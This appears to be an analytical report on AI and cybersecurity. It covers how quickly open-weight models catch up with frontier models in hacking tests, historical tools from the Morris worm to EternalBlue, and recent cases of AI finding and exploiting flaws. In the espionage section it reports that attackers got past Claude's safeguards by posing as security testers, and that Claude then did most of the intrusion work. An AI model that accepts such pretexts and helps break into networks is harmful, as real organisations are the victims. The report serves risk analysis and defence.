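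A made-up example shows how the two work together. Suppose that each additional point of performance requires ten times as much computation, and that efficiency improves tenfold every two years. (In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for a tenth of the price, which implies about this rate.) Three developers spend the same amount on each new model, and a model needs nine points to break into a typical company's network.

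| Year | Cost of nine points | Leader, spending $100 million | Follower, spending $10 million | Small group, spending $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | $100 million | **9** | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | $10 million | 10 | **9** | 8 |
| 6 | $1 million | 11 | 10 | **9** |

The leader can break into the network in year 2, the follower in year 4 and the small group in year 6. By then the leader has reached 11 points and is as far ahead as it was at the start, but a thief with a nine-point model can still break into a company whose defences have not improved. The leader's advantage protects people only if somebody uses it for defence, as Pilz and colleagues recommend.

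In practice, the leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and kept some of their best methods secret, and both lengthen the lag before others catch up. A performance ceiling shortens the lag because it leaves the leaders little room to improve. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s.

The biggest complication is that people can use models they did not train. Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. If the follower in the example released its nine-point model this way in year 4, the small group would have it immediately instead of in year 6. Thieves could also steal a model's weights. Anyone who obtained a copy would avoid the cost of training, much as the people behind WannaCry used American hacking tools without having to develop them.

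### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models appeal to people who want to attack computers because users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, therefore measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

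AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a program functions, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

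AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it was bad at long tasks in general.

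*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government body CAISI, supports the more favourable comparison, finding the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated it higher, level with leading American models, in tests of investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. An open-weight model may be closer to the frontier in those skills than in carrying out a long attack, which would also fit AISI's results.

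Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6, but when both were used to write exploits for one version of Firefox, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice, according to the anonymous blog post *Everything an AI Knows about another AI* (2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. In July, it therefore warned that open-weight models' lag behind older models might be a poor guide to how long they would need to match Mythos Preview.

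On 8 December AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Anthropic's June model with one from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four months to the model's release and five to the release of its weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

The comparison used three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. There were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better, but the results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 is much better. Neither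 model completed the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already done, so the leading models had advanced in the meantime.

Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. But the networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautioned that the results do not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

This lag is much shorter than the two years in the made-up example. If efficiency improved at the rate in that example, a follower four to seven months behind would be spending between half and two-thirds as much as the leader. Chinese companies may be spending that much, or efficiency may be improving faster. The companies may also be learning from the leaders' own models. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 partly by *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. Z.ai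 did not respond when Axios asked about this. If the suggestion is true, the American companies are paying for part of their rivals' progress, as the Manhattan Project did for the Soviet bomb.

The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their models' weights. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety testing with selected partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A longer delay, or a decision not to publish at all, would keep a model from most attackers even if its developer had caught up with the leaders.

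### The forecast of 6 to 18 months

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reportedly expected other AI developers to have similar models within 6 to 18 months. That figure comes from *Everything an AI Knows about another AI*, a weak source, but Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) gives better support for the upper end. On 13 April it quoted Jack Clark saying that Mythos was "not a special model". He expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, and open-source models from China to have the same abilities within a year and a half.

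The forecast period runs from October 2026 to October 2027, counted from the announcement on 7 April. Whether the forecast was right depends on who has to match the model and on which tasks.

A rival company caught up in far less than six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April, and AISI counted it with Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps it had seen. *How good is Mythos?* reports scores of 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, a test that uses flaws in real software. One test cannot establish that the two were equal overall, but even on the stricter standard, a competitor had caught up in about three months. Epoch AI reported that by July, a later OpenAI model and Mythos 5 could both consistently take over AISI's older, 32-step simulated network.

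Open-weight models took about seven months to match Mythos Preview, if Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a match. That is near the short end of the forecast and less than half the time Clark allowed. Moreover, AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview. Kimi may not count, however, because AISI tested a different kind of ability. Mythos Preview became famous for finding unknown flaws in real software, whereas AISI tested Kimi on attacking simulated networks with flaws planted by AISI's experts. Kimi may be less good at finding unknown flaws.

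In June, Martin reports, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, but by November anyone could download a Chinese model that did about as well in AISI's tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027.

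## Hacking tools before AI: fuzzing, public exploit kits and leaked exploits

For decades programmers have shared tools that make it easier to attack computers. Some find new flaws, some check machines for known ones, and some let people use exploits they could not have written themselves. Several of these tools caused alarm when they appeared. They are closer precedents for AI vulnerability discovery than bombs or nerve agents, because they involve the same kinds of flaw and the same slow patching.

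### The Morris worm, 1988

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford traces the idea to a 1975 novel by John Brunner. In the late 1970s, researchers at Xerox built real worms to do useful work on groups of cooperating machines. On the evening of 2 November 1988, a Cornell University graduate student named Robert T. Morris released one on the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers.

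Morris's worm exploited two software flaws, guessed passwords, and used a feature that let people move between machines without typing a password. One of the flaws was much like Ferry's. A program that looked up information about users set aside 512 bytes for each request, and the worm sent 536. A skilled intruder could already have done any of this by hand, one machine at a time, but once Morris had written the worm, it repeated the attacks automatically.

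The worm destroyed no files but overloaded machines, probably because one copy in seven never checked whether another copy was already running. Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers, but according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, that number came from taking an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected and applying it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely, and put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

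Whether this counts as a first harm is debatable. Morris released the worm deliberately, but he said at his trial that he had not intended any damage, and Spafford notes that the code contained no instructions to cause any. The court convicted him anyway and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

Experts told GAO that with a few changes the worm could have erased files, or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks. Worse worms eventually appeared, including Code Red in July 2001, which infected more than 350,000 computers through a software flaw.

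Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, posted patches for both flaws within about a day, and most sites had removed the worm by the second evening. But more than a month later, several manufacturers had not sent patches to their customers. That same winter, intruders broke into several sites through a different flaw, in a file-transfer program, which Berkeley had patched in October. Staff at the Mitre Corporation had patched many of their computers but missed the one the intruders found. At the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, the intruders got in through machines whose manufacturer had not yet supplied a patch. People were therefore exploiting the patch gap in the internet's early years, before anyone had tools to speed them up.

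### Fuzzing

In the autumn of 1988, the same season the Morris worm spread, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. The rain added stray characters to what he typed, and to his surprise they crashed ordinary programs.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, turned this accident into a method. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced long strings of random characters, and fed them to 88 standard programs on several versions of Unix. On each version, roughly a quarter to a third of those tested crashed or froze, even where the manufacturer had tested the system before selling it. One of the bugs came from the same programming habit that had let the Morris worm in, and the researchers warned that others might also be security holes.

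*Fuzzing* now means any automatic testing with large numbers of random or damaged inputs. It is attractive because the tester doesn't need to understand the program. A fuzzer run on Ferry in 2011 would probably soon have tried an overlong file name. But most programs reject purely random input because it doesn't look like the kind of file they expect, such as a video. Modern fuzzers therefore start with valid files and change them slightly. They record which parts of the program each file causes to run, keep the files that reach new parts, and change those again. After millions of attempts, they have usually reached code that no human tester would have thought of trying.

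Software makers were slow to benefit from fuzzing. When Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1995, they found the programs noticeably more reliable, but many still failed. The largest defensive effort began only in December 2016, when Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software for free. Google was responding to Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 that let anyone read passwords and other secrets from the memory of servers using a popular encryption library. By May 2025 OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects.

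That is good evidence that defenders can use a low-effort method of finding flaws on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence that fuzzing has helped defenders more than attackers, because attackers also use fuzzers and don't publish their totals, and no one knows how many of the 13,000 flaws an attacker would have found. Defenders did have a practical advantage, since a software maker can fuzz a program before releasing it and an outsider usually cannot.

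A fuzzer produces a crash, and a person then has to work out whether an attacker could use it, which took Ferry's tester a week. Mythos Preview also wrote exploits, and it found the old flaw in FFmpeg that automated tools had missed. The flyingpenguin blog post *America Prepares as Anthropic Mythos is 100X More Deadly* is therefore not quite right to dismiss it as "a much faster fuzzer". The post also argues that faster discovery means faster patching, but by late May maintainers had fixed few of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, has had almost ten years to make its reports part of the maintainers' routine.

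### SATAN, 1995

Fuzzing caused little public alarm. A much less powerful program, which could not find a single new flaw, caused a great deal.

Dan Farmer, an American security specialist, and Wietse Venema, a Dutch computer scientist, had argued in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It* that administrators could not protect their machines without knowing how intruders worked. On 5 April 1995 they released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, a free program that automatically examined computers over the internet, listed known weaknesses and pointed the user to the patches. It did not break into the computers. Before SATAN, an administrator or an intruder had to know what to look for and test each machine by hand.

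*Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) collected some of the reactions. The head of the US Defense Department's computer-security team compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Donn Parker, a security consultant, compared it to giving away rocket launchers at the local library. Farmer himself expected the program to do "some serious damage to some people". The hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen an early copy.

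Farmer also lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired* reported that the company had come under considerable pressure to discipline him. Farmer remembered it a little differently in Farrow (2014), *Interview with Dan Farmer*. He said a vice president and some lawyers had given him the choice of turning SATAN into a company product, giving it only to the company's customers, or dropping it, and that he refused and left.

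People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times in its first few weeks, according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026). Two days after the release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, asked sarcastically whether everyone was still there. He thought the program was too big and clumsy to appeal to intruders, but he sold a rival scanner, which gave him a reason to dismiss it. A month later, Parker conceded that the disaster had not happened yet.

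This can be checked against figures from the emergency centre, now called CERT/CC, that the US government funded after the Morris worm to collect reports of break-ins. Its *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* show 2,341 incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, the first year in which growth slowed. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, re-examined the centre's records and counted a slight fall instead. He found scanners of any kind in only 2.6 per cent of the incidents from 1989 to 1995.

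If SATAN caused a wave of attacks, it was too small to show up in these numbers. But the numbers are rough. CERT/CC warned that other response teams were by then receiving many of the reports, and that some sites had stopped reporting attacks they could handle themselves. The records often didn't include which tools an intruder had used, and victims may not have known themselves.

Evidence of the promised benefit is just as hard to find. In late 1996, 20 months after SATAN became available to administrators free of charge, Farmer scanned about 2,200 computers, mostly the websites of banks, newspapers, government bodies and other prominent organisations. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reports that nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites had serious potential weaknesses, about twice the rate among randomly chosen sites. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) notes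 that intruders had recently defaced the websites of the Justice Department and the CIA. Security may still have improved, since there is no similar survey from before SATAN's release for comparison.

Pessimists Archive, in a post sponsored by a free-speech organisation, compares the episode to the worries about Mythos Preview. The critics of 1995 were wrong about the scale of the danger. But SATAN recognised only widely known weaknesses, and its developers said when they released it that intruders already had "much more capable (read intrusive) tools". The developers had such tools themselves and chose not to release them. SATAN is therefore a poor guide to a program that finds unknown flaws and writes the exploits.

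### Metasploit, 2003

Farmer and Venema had withheld working exploits, but in October 2003 the American programmer H. D. Moore released a free collection of them called Metasploit. The first version had eleven exploits, and later versions had thousands.

Metasploit separates the exploit, which gets into the computer, from the *payload*, which is the code the user wants to run there. The user picks a target, an exploit and a payload, and the program combines them. Before Metasploit, someone who wanted to use another person's exploit usually had to find it on a mailing list, make sure it wasn't a trap, and rewrite parts of it. Metasploit made known flaws much easier to use, but it didn't make new ones easier to discover. Of the tools discussed so far, it is the clearest example of a device that others can use.

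People feared that Metasploit would help "script kiddies", who attack computers with programs they don't understand. Some of them did use it, and so did professional criminals and hackers working for governments. It also became a standard tool for *penetration testers*, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. Administrators who doubt that a flaw is serious tend to change their minds when a tester exploits it in front of them. In 2009 the security company Rapid7 bought the project and kept the basic version free.

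Flaws with a Metasploit exploit are more likely than others to be used in real attacks, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public system for predicting attacks, uses the existence of such an exploit as one of its signals. This doesn't prove that Metasploit causes the attacks, because its contributors and attackers both prefer flaws that are common, serious and easy to exploit. Some flaws are added only because criminals are already using them. A free exploit probably makes some difference, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the qualities that already attract attackers to the flaw.

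### Exploits from patches, 2008

A person still had to write each exploit in Metasploit. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), by David Brumley and three colleagues, showed that a computer could do part of that job, starting from the software maker's patch.

Their method compares the old and new versions of a program to find checks that the patch added. In Ferry's case, it would find the new length check. It then works backwards through the program and writes a set of equations describing an input that would reach the check and fail it. Another program solves the equations to produce an input that the new version rejects but the old version accepts and mishandles.

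This worked for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. Brumley and his colleagues worried about how companies distribute patches. Windows Update did not reach every computer at once, so an attacker who received a patch early could attack the machines still waiting for it. They suggested sending out encrypted patches, then releasing the key to everyone at the same time.

The results were more limited than the title suggested. Some of the inputs only crashed the target, and turning a crash into control of the machine still took skill. The method also worked only on patches that added a simple check, and many don't. Attackers kept comparing patches by hand, and no major attack seems to have relied on the automatic version. The demonstration was sound, and it came many years before criminals had AI models that could analyze patches for them.

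### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

On 4 August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a hacking contest in Las Vegas for systems that worked without human help. Seven teams each entered a system running on its own supercomputer. The systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them in their rivals' copies, and patch their own copies without breaking them. Mayhem, built by a company Brumley had co-founded, won the first prize of $2 million.

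The contest showed that a machine could do everything from finding a flaw to repairing it within hours, without human help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried about what would happen if someone used such a system on the real internet, and called on researchers to agree on safety rules first.

That has not happened with any of the seven, as far as anyone knows, even though one team published its system's source code. The systems were built for a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had written for the contest, with seven basic operations where a real one has hundreds. When Mayhem played against the best human teams later that week, it came last. The contest was therefore a laboratory demonstration, and the quiet years after it reflect the difficulty of real software more than anyone's restraint.

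### EternalBlue, March to June 2017

Unlike these tools, EternalBlue led to a disaster that can be dated. It was a finished exploit that its makers had never meant to share.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. Its exploit for the flaw, EternalBlue, could take over a computer without the owner clicking on anything. The agency reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years. It warned Microsoft about the flaw when it realised that somebody had stolen its tools.

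| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 | – |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 0 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | 74 |

Within about ten days of the leak, internet scans found tens of thousands of computers with a backdoor from the same collection of stolen tools. By 2 May, and possibly as early as 24 April, a group of criminals was using EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. This was a mild form of theft, so the first known harm came 10 to 18 days after the leak.

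WannaCry was a worm that encrypted the victim's files and demanded $300 or more to restore them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries over a few days. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The worm stopped if it found a certain web address, and Marcus Hutchins, a young British researcher, limited the damage by noticing this on the first afternoon and registering the address. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

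NotPetya also demanded a ransom, but victims who paid it could not get their files back. Russian military hackers had planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. From there it spread to the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, each of which lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Not all of the damage was due to EternalBlue, because NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to get into machines that had been patched.

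Nearly all of WannaCry's victims, by contrast, would have been safe with the patch. Most were running Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released it two months earlier, but like Mitre in 1988, they had not installed the available fix. Some had older versions that Microsoft no longer supported and did not patch for the general public until after the attack.

EternalBlue shows that serious harm can follow within weeks once a finished exploit is public, but hardly any of the many hundreds of exploits already in Metasploit in 2017 had led to comparable harm. EternalBlue was unusually reliable, worked on computers all over the world, and could spread by itself. Two governments also had reasons to use it, North Korea for money and Russia for its conflict with Ukraine.

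The interval is quite different if it is measured from the exploit's first use. The NSA had been using it to spy, and if copying a foreign government's files counts as stealing, the first harm came years before the patch or the leak. The public didn't know about the spying, so an outsider who knew of the flaw in early 2017 would have thought it harmless.

### The dispute over publishing flaws

The arguments about SATAN and Metasploit rested on an older one about what a person who finds a flaw should do with it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) distinguishes two answers. Under *full disclosure*, the finder immediately makes all the details public. Under *coordinated disclosure*, which Ferry's tester chose, the finder tells the software's maker privately and tells the public after a delay that leaves time for a fix.

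Supporters of full disclosure point first to manufacturers, many of which put off expensive repairs in the 1980s and 1990s when only they knew about a flaw. Officials at one manufacturer told GAO that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Publishing a flaw made delay embarrassing. It also let customers protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty program, and took away the advantage of intruders who already knew about the flaw. Spafford had argued in 1989 that restricting information would not stop a determined attacker but would reduce the number of people able to help. University programmers stopped the Morris worm by sharing what they found.

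*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora and three colleagues, provides decent evidence for the point about manufacturers. It found that once a flaw was public, the software's manufacturer was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The case against publishing exploits is that most attackers are not determined experts and use what others have written, so publication turns a flaw that a few people could exploit into one that thousands can. In 2001, after Code Red and several other worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft complained that researchers had in effect given blueprints to the people who wrote them. Microsoft had an interest in saying this, but the next major worm supported his argument. In August 2002 the British researcher David Litchfield published sample code for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database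 software, a few weeks after the patch came out. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer used the flaw to infect about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Litchfield recognised his own code in it and wondered publicly whether he should keep publishing exploits.

Slammer came about six months after the patch, long enough that supporters of full disclosure could fairly blame administrators for not installing it. Opponents could reply that administrators were widely known to patch late.

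Most security researchers eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, a compromise in which they warn the maker privately and publish the flaw after a delay. Setting a deadline for publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. According to Hall and colleagues, researchers now regard both the private warning and the later publication as good practice. Many companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and academic conferences routinely accept papers describing attacks, which used to be controversial. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder, but relying on secrecy is a mistake because the flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it.

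The NSA did neither of these things with EternalBlue. It kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for as long as the secret was useful. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. The agency could answer that it had gathered valuable intelligence in those years, but outsiders cannot weigh that intelligence against the damage.

Researchers still disagree about how long to wait before disclosing a flaw publicly and whether to publish a working exploit with it. The usual 90-day wait assumes that nobody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. That assumption was reasonable when finding a flaw took an expert several weeks.

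## AI vulnerability discovery: from the first finds to the first attacks

In early October 2024 Big Sleep, an AI system built by Google's Project Zero security team and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, found a flaw in SQLite, a small database program built into many other programs. Google's staff told SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so no users were at risk. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

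Less than a year later, spies were using an AI agent to break into companies and government agencies. The time between those two dates may not be the interval from milestone to first harm, because the agent did many other jobs besides looking for flaws and may not have found any new ones. The attacks that followed are also hard to classify, so the length of the interval depends heavily on which attacks are counted.

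### Finding flaws: Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

The Big Sleep team gave its AI agent recent changes to SQLite, along with the programmers' descriptions, and asked it to look for related problems that remained. When a programmer fixes a flaw, there is often a similar one nearby, and attackers know to look for it. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, read the code, wrote test inputs and ran them. One early test failed because it needed a component that was not installed, so the agent looked for a substitute. It eventually crashed the program through a bug only loosely related to the change it had started from. The bug was in a function that treated −1, which SQLite uses to mark a special case, as an ordinary position in a list.

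Language models sometimes describe flaws that do not exist, but the team could confirm this one by running the agent's input and watching SQLite crash. They also ran an ordinary fuzzer, which did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. OSS-Fuzz had missed it because its version of SQLite lacked the relevant component. The team still called the results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer designed for the particular program would probably do at least as well.

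Google had chosen SQLite because another AI system had found a less serious flaw in it earlier that year, in a contest run by DARPA, the agency behind the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016. The new contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the seven finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. This was a considerable advance on the systems of 2016, which had worked only on DARPA's stripped-down operating system, but the contest rewarded finding and repairing flaws and did not test whether the systems could carry out attacks.

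### Writing exploits: Heelan's experiments

Ferry's tester needed a week to turn her crash into an exploit. In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that AI agents could often do this kind of work in under an hour.

Heelan built one agent on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and another on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both had to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. The flaw was a zero-day that an earlier agent of his had found, so there was no published exploit to copy. Heelan set six tasks with different goals and protections, and the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six tasks and Opus 4.5 solved four. A full run with Opus cost about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150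 including the other attempts he was running at the same time.

Another program checked whether each exploit worked. QuickJS cannot normally open a network connection, for example, so if a connection arrived after the exploit ran, the exploit had worked.

Heelan cautioned that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox. Heelan also cautioned that the agents got past its protections through weaknesses human experts already knew about, although the agents combined these weaknesses in new ways.

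He concluded that the number of exploits a group can write will soon depend on how much computing it can pay for rather than how many hackers it employs. For that to happen, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help and have a quick, reliable way to test whether it has succeeded. Exploit writing meets both conditions. An attacker can also work in private on a copy of the software and fail as often as necessary.

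A single mistake while moving around inside somebody else's network can alert the defenders and end the attack. Heelan thought his experiments provided much less information about this part of an attack. He also asked AI companies to test their models on hard, real targets and publish the results, even if the models produced no exploits.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic published results of roughly that kind on 7 April 2026, and the number was well above zero. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with an input that triggered the flaw. The researchers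 ran many copies at once and gave each a different file so they would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then judged whether each report was real and important.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was in code that tracks which parts of a message have arrived. It combined two mistakes, the first of which was a missing check that was normally harmless. The second could do damage only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one. That can happen, though it looks impossible, because computers store such numbers in a fixed amount of space, and comparisons go wrong when the values are far enough apart. The missing check let an outsider send a value that far away and crash the machine remotely.

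The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. An attacker would have to budget for the total, which a criminal gang could still easily afford.

In the video software FFmpeg, a counter could reach a number that the program had reserved to mean "nothing here". The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a revision in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the vulnerability critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

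The two best-known finds are therefore better evidence that the model can find flaws than that it can exploit them. Other results were more worrying. Without human help, the model wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server running FreeBSD, another operating system. It also wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, it took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 managed none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. It did not always succeed. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' data apart but could not write a working exploit for it.

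Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this. The abilities came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so other developers were likely to produce models with the same abilities, whether or not they wanted to.

A company's claims about its own model need checking. False reports of memory errors are easy to discard because an automatic tool detects when a program writes where it should not. Severity is more a matter of judgement. Outside contractors who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. In Anthropic's larger May sample, only 62 per cent of the reports that the model had rated high or critical turned out to be that serious. The two samples may not be comparable, but the larger one suggests that the model tends to overrate severity.

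More than 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch in April, so Anthropic could not publish the details. For some, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the relevant document, which will let anyone confirm later that the document existed at the time. In an outside test, AISI found the model to be "a step up over previous frontier models", according to the institute's summary, reposted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

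In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to combine its exploits into complete attacks. Other models soon became comparable. The testing company Irregular, quoted by Epoch AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had discovered several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, while attempting a set of test problems.

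### A reporter's six hours

All of these experiments relied on specialists. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes a journalist with no coding experience trying to find a software vulnerability with two free AI models.

Greg Otto, a writer for the computer security news site CyberScoop, used Google's Gemini to look for a software flaw. It advised him to avoid abandoned software and anything that thousands of experts had already examined. He chose a file manager that more than 40,000 websites had installed to use with WordPress, a popular publishing program. He followed Gemini's directions on what to search for in the code, at first without knowing what the terms meant. After six hours he had found, tested and reported a flaw that could let an attacker trick a site administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. An outside company confirmed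 the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had much less success with AI, probably in part because their work involved handling cells. Looking for software flaws requires only reading and typing, and the computer responds immediately when something is wrong.

Still, Otto was one person who found one flaw, and he reported it without building an attack on it. He knew the industry well, chose a kind of software in which flaws are common, and might not have published an article if he had spent six hours and found nothing. Nobody has yet run a trial like Hong and colleagues' with software, which would show how often beginners fail. Otto's experiment does show that by November 2026 anyone could use AI to find some real flaws, and free models may have been good enough earlier.

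### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers were using AI models before the free ones became that good. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into other organisations, and it announced the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself.

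The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a small number of them (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*).

This campaign was deliberate and had real victims, so it is a strong candidate for the first harm from AI hacking. It is less clear whether it was the first harm from AI *vulnerability discovery*. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) lists vulnerability discovery among the steps that Claude performed, along with reconnaissance and preparing stolen data for removal. But hackers also use that phrase for checking which known weaknesses a network has, as SATAN did in 1995. The campaign is better evidence that an agent can do most of the work of an intrusion than that it can find previously unknown flaws.

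The case is also relevant to the part of hacking that Heelan was unsure about, since Claude was working in live networks. He mentioned it, but took it only as proof that organisations were trying to automate such work. That was a fair reading, since a small number of about 30 attempts succeeded.

### The criminals' zero-day, May 2026

On 11 May 2026, Google announced that it had found a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second login check after the password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. It worked only if the attacker already had a valid password.

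The evidence for AI came from the script itself, which had many tutorial-style explanatory comments, an unusually neat layout, a help menu, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. A criminal writing a script for their own zero-day would be unlikely to add a help menu or a fictitious severity score. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped, though it did not believe the model was its own Gemini.

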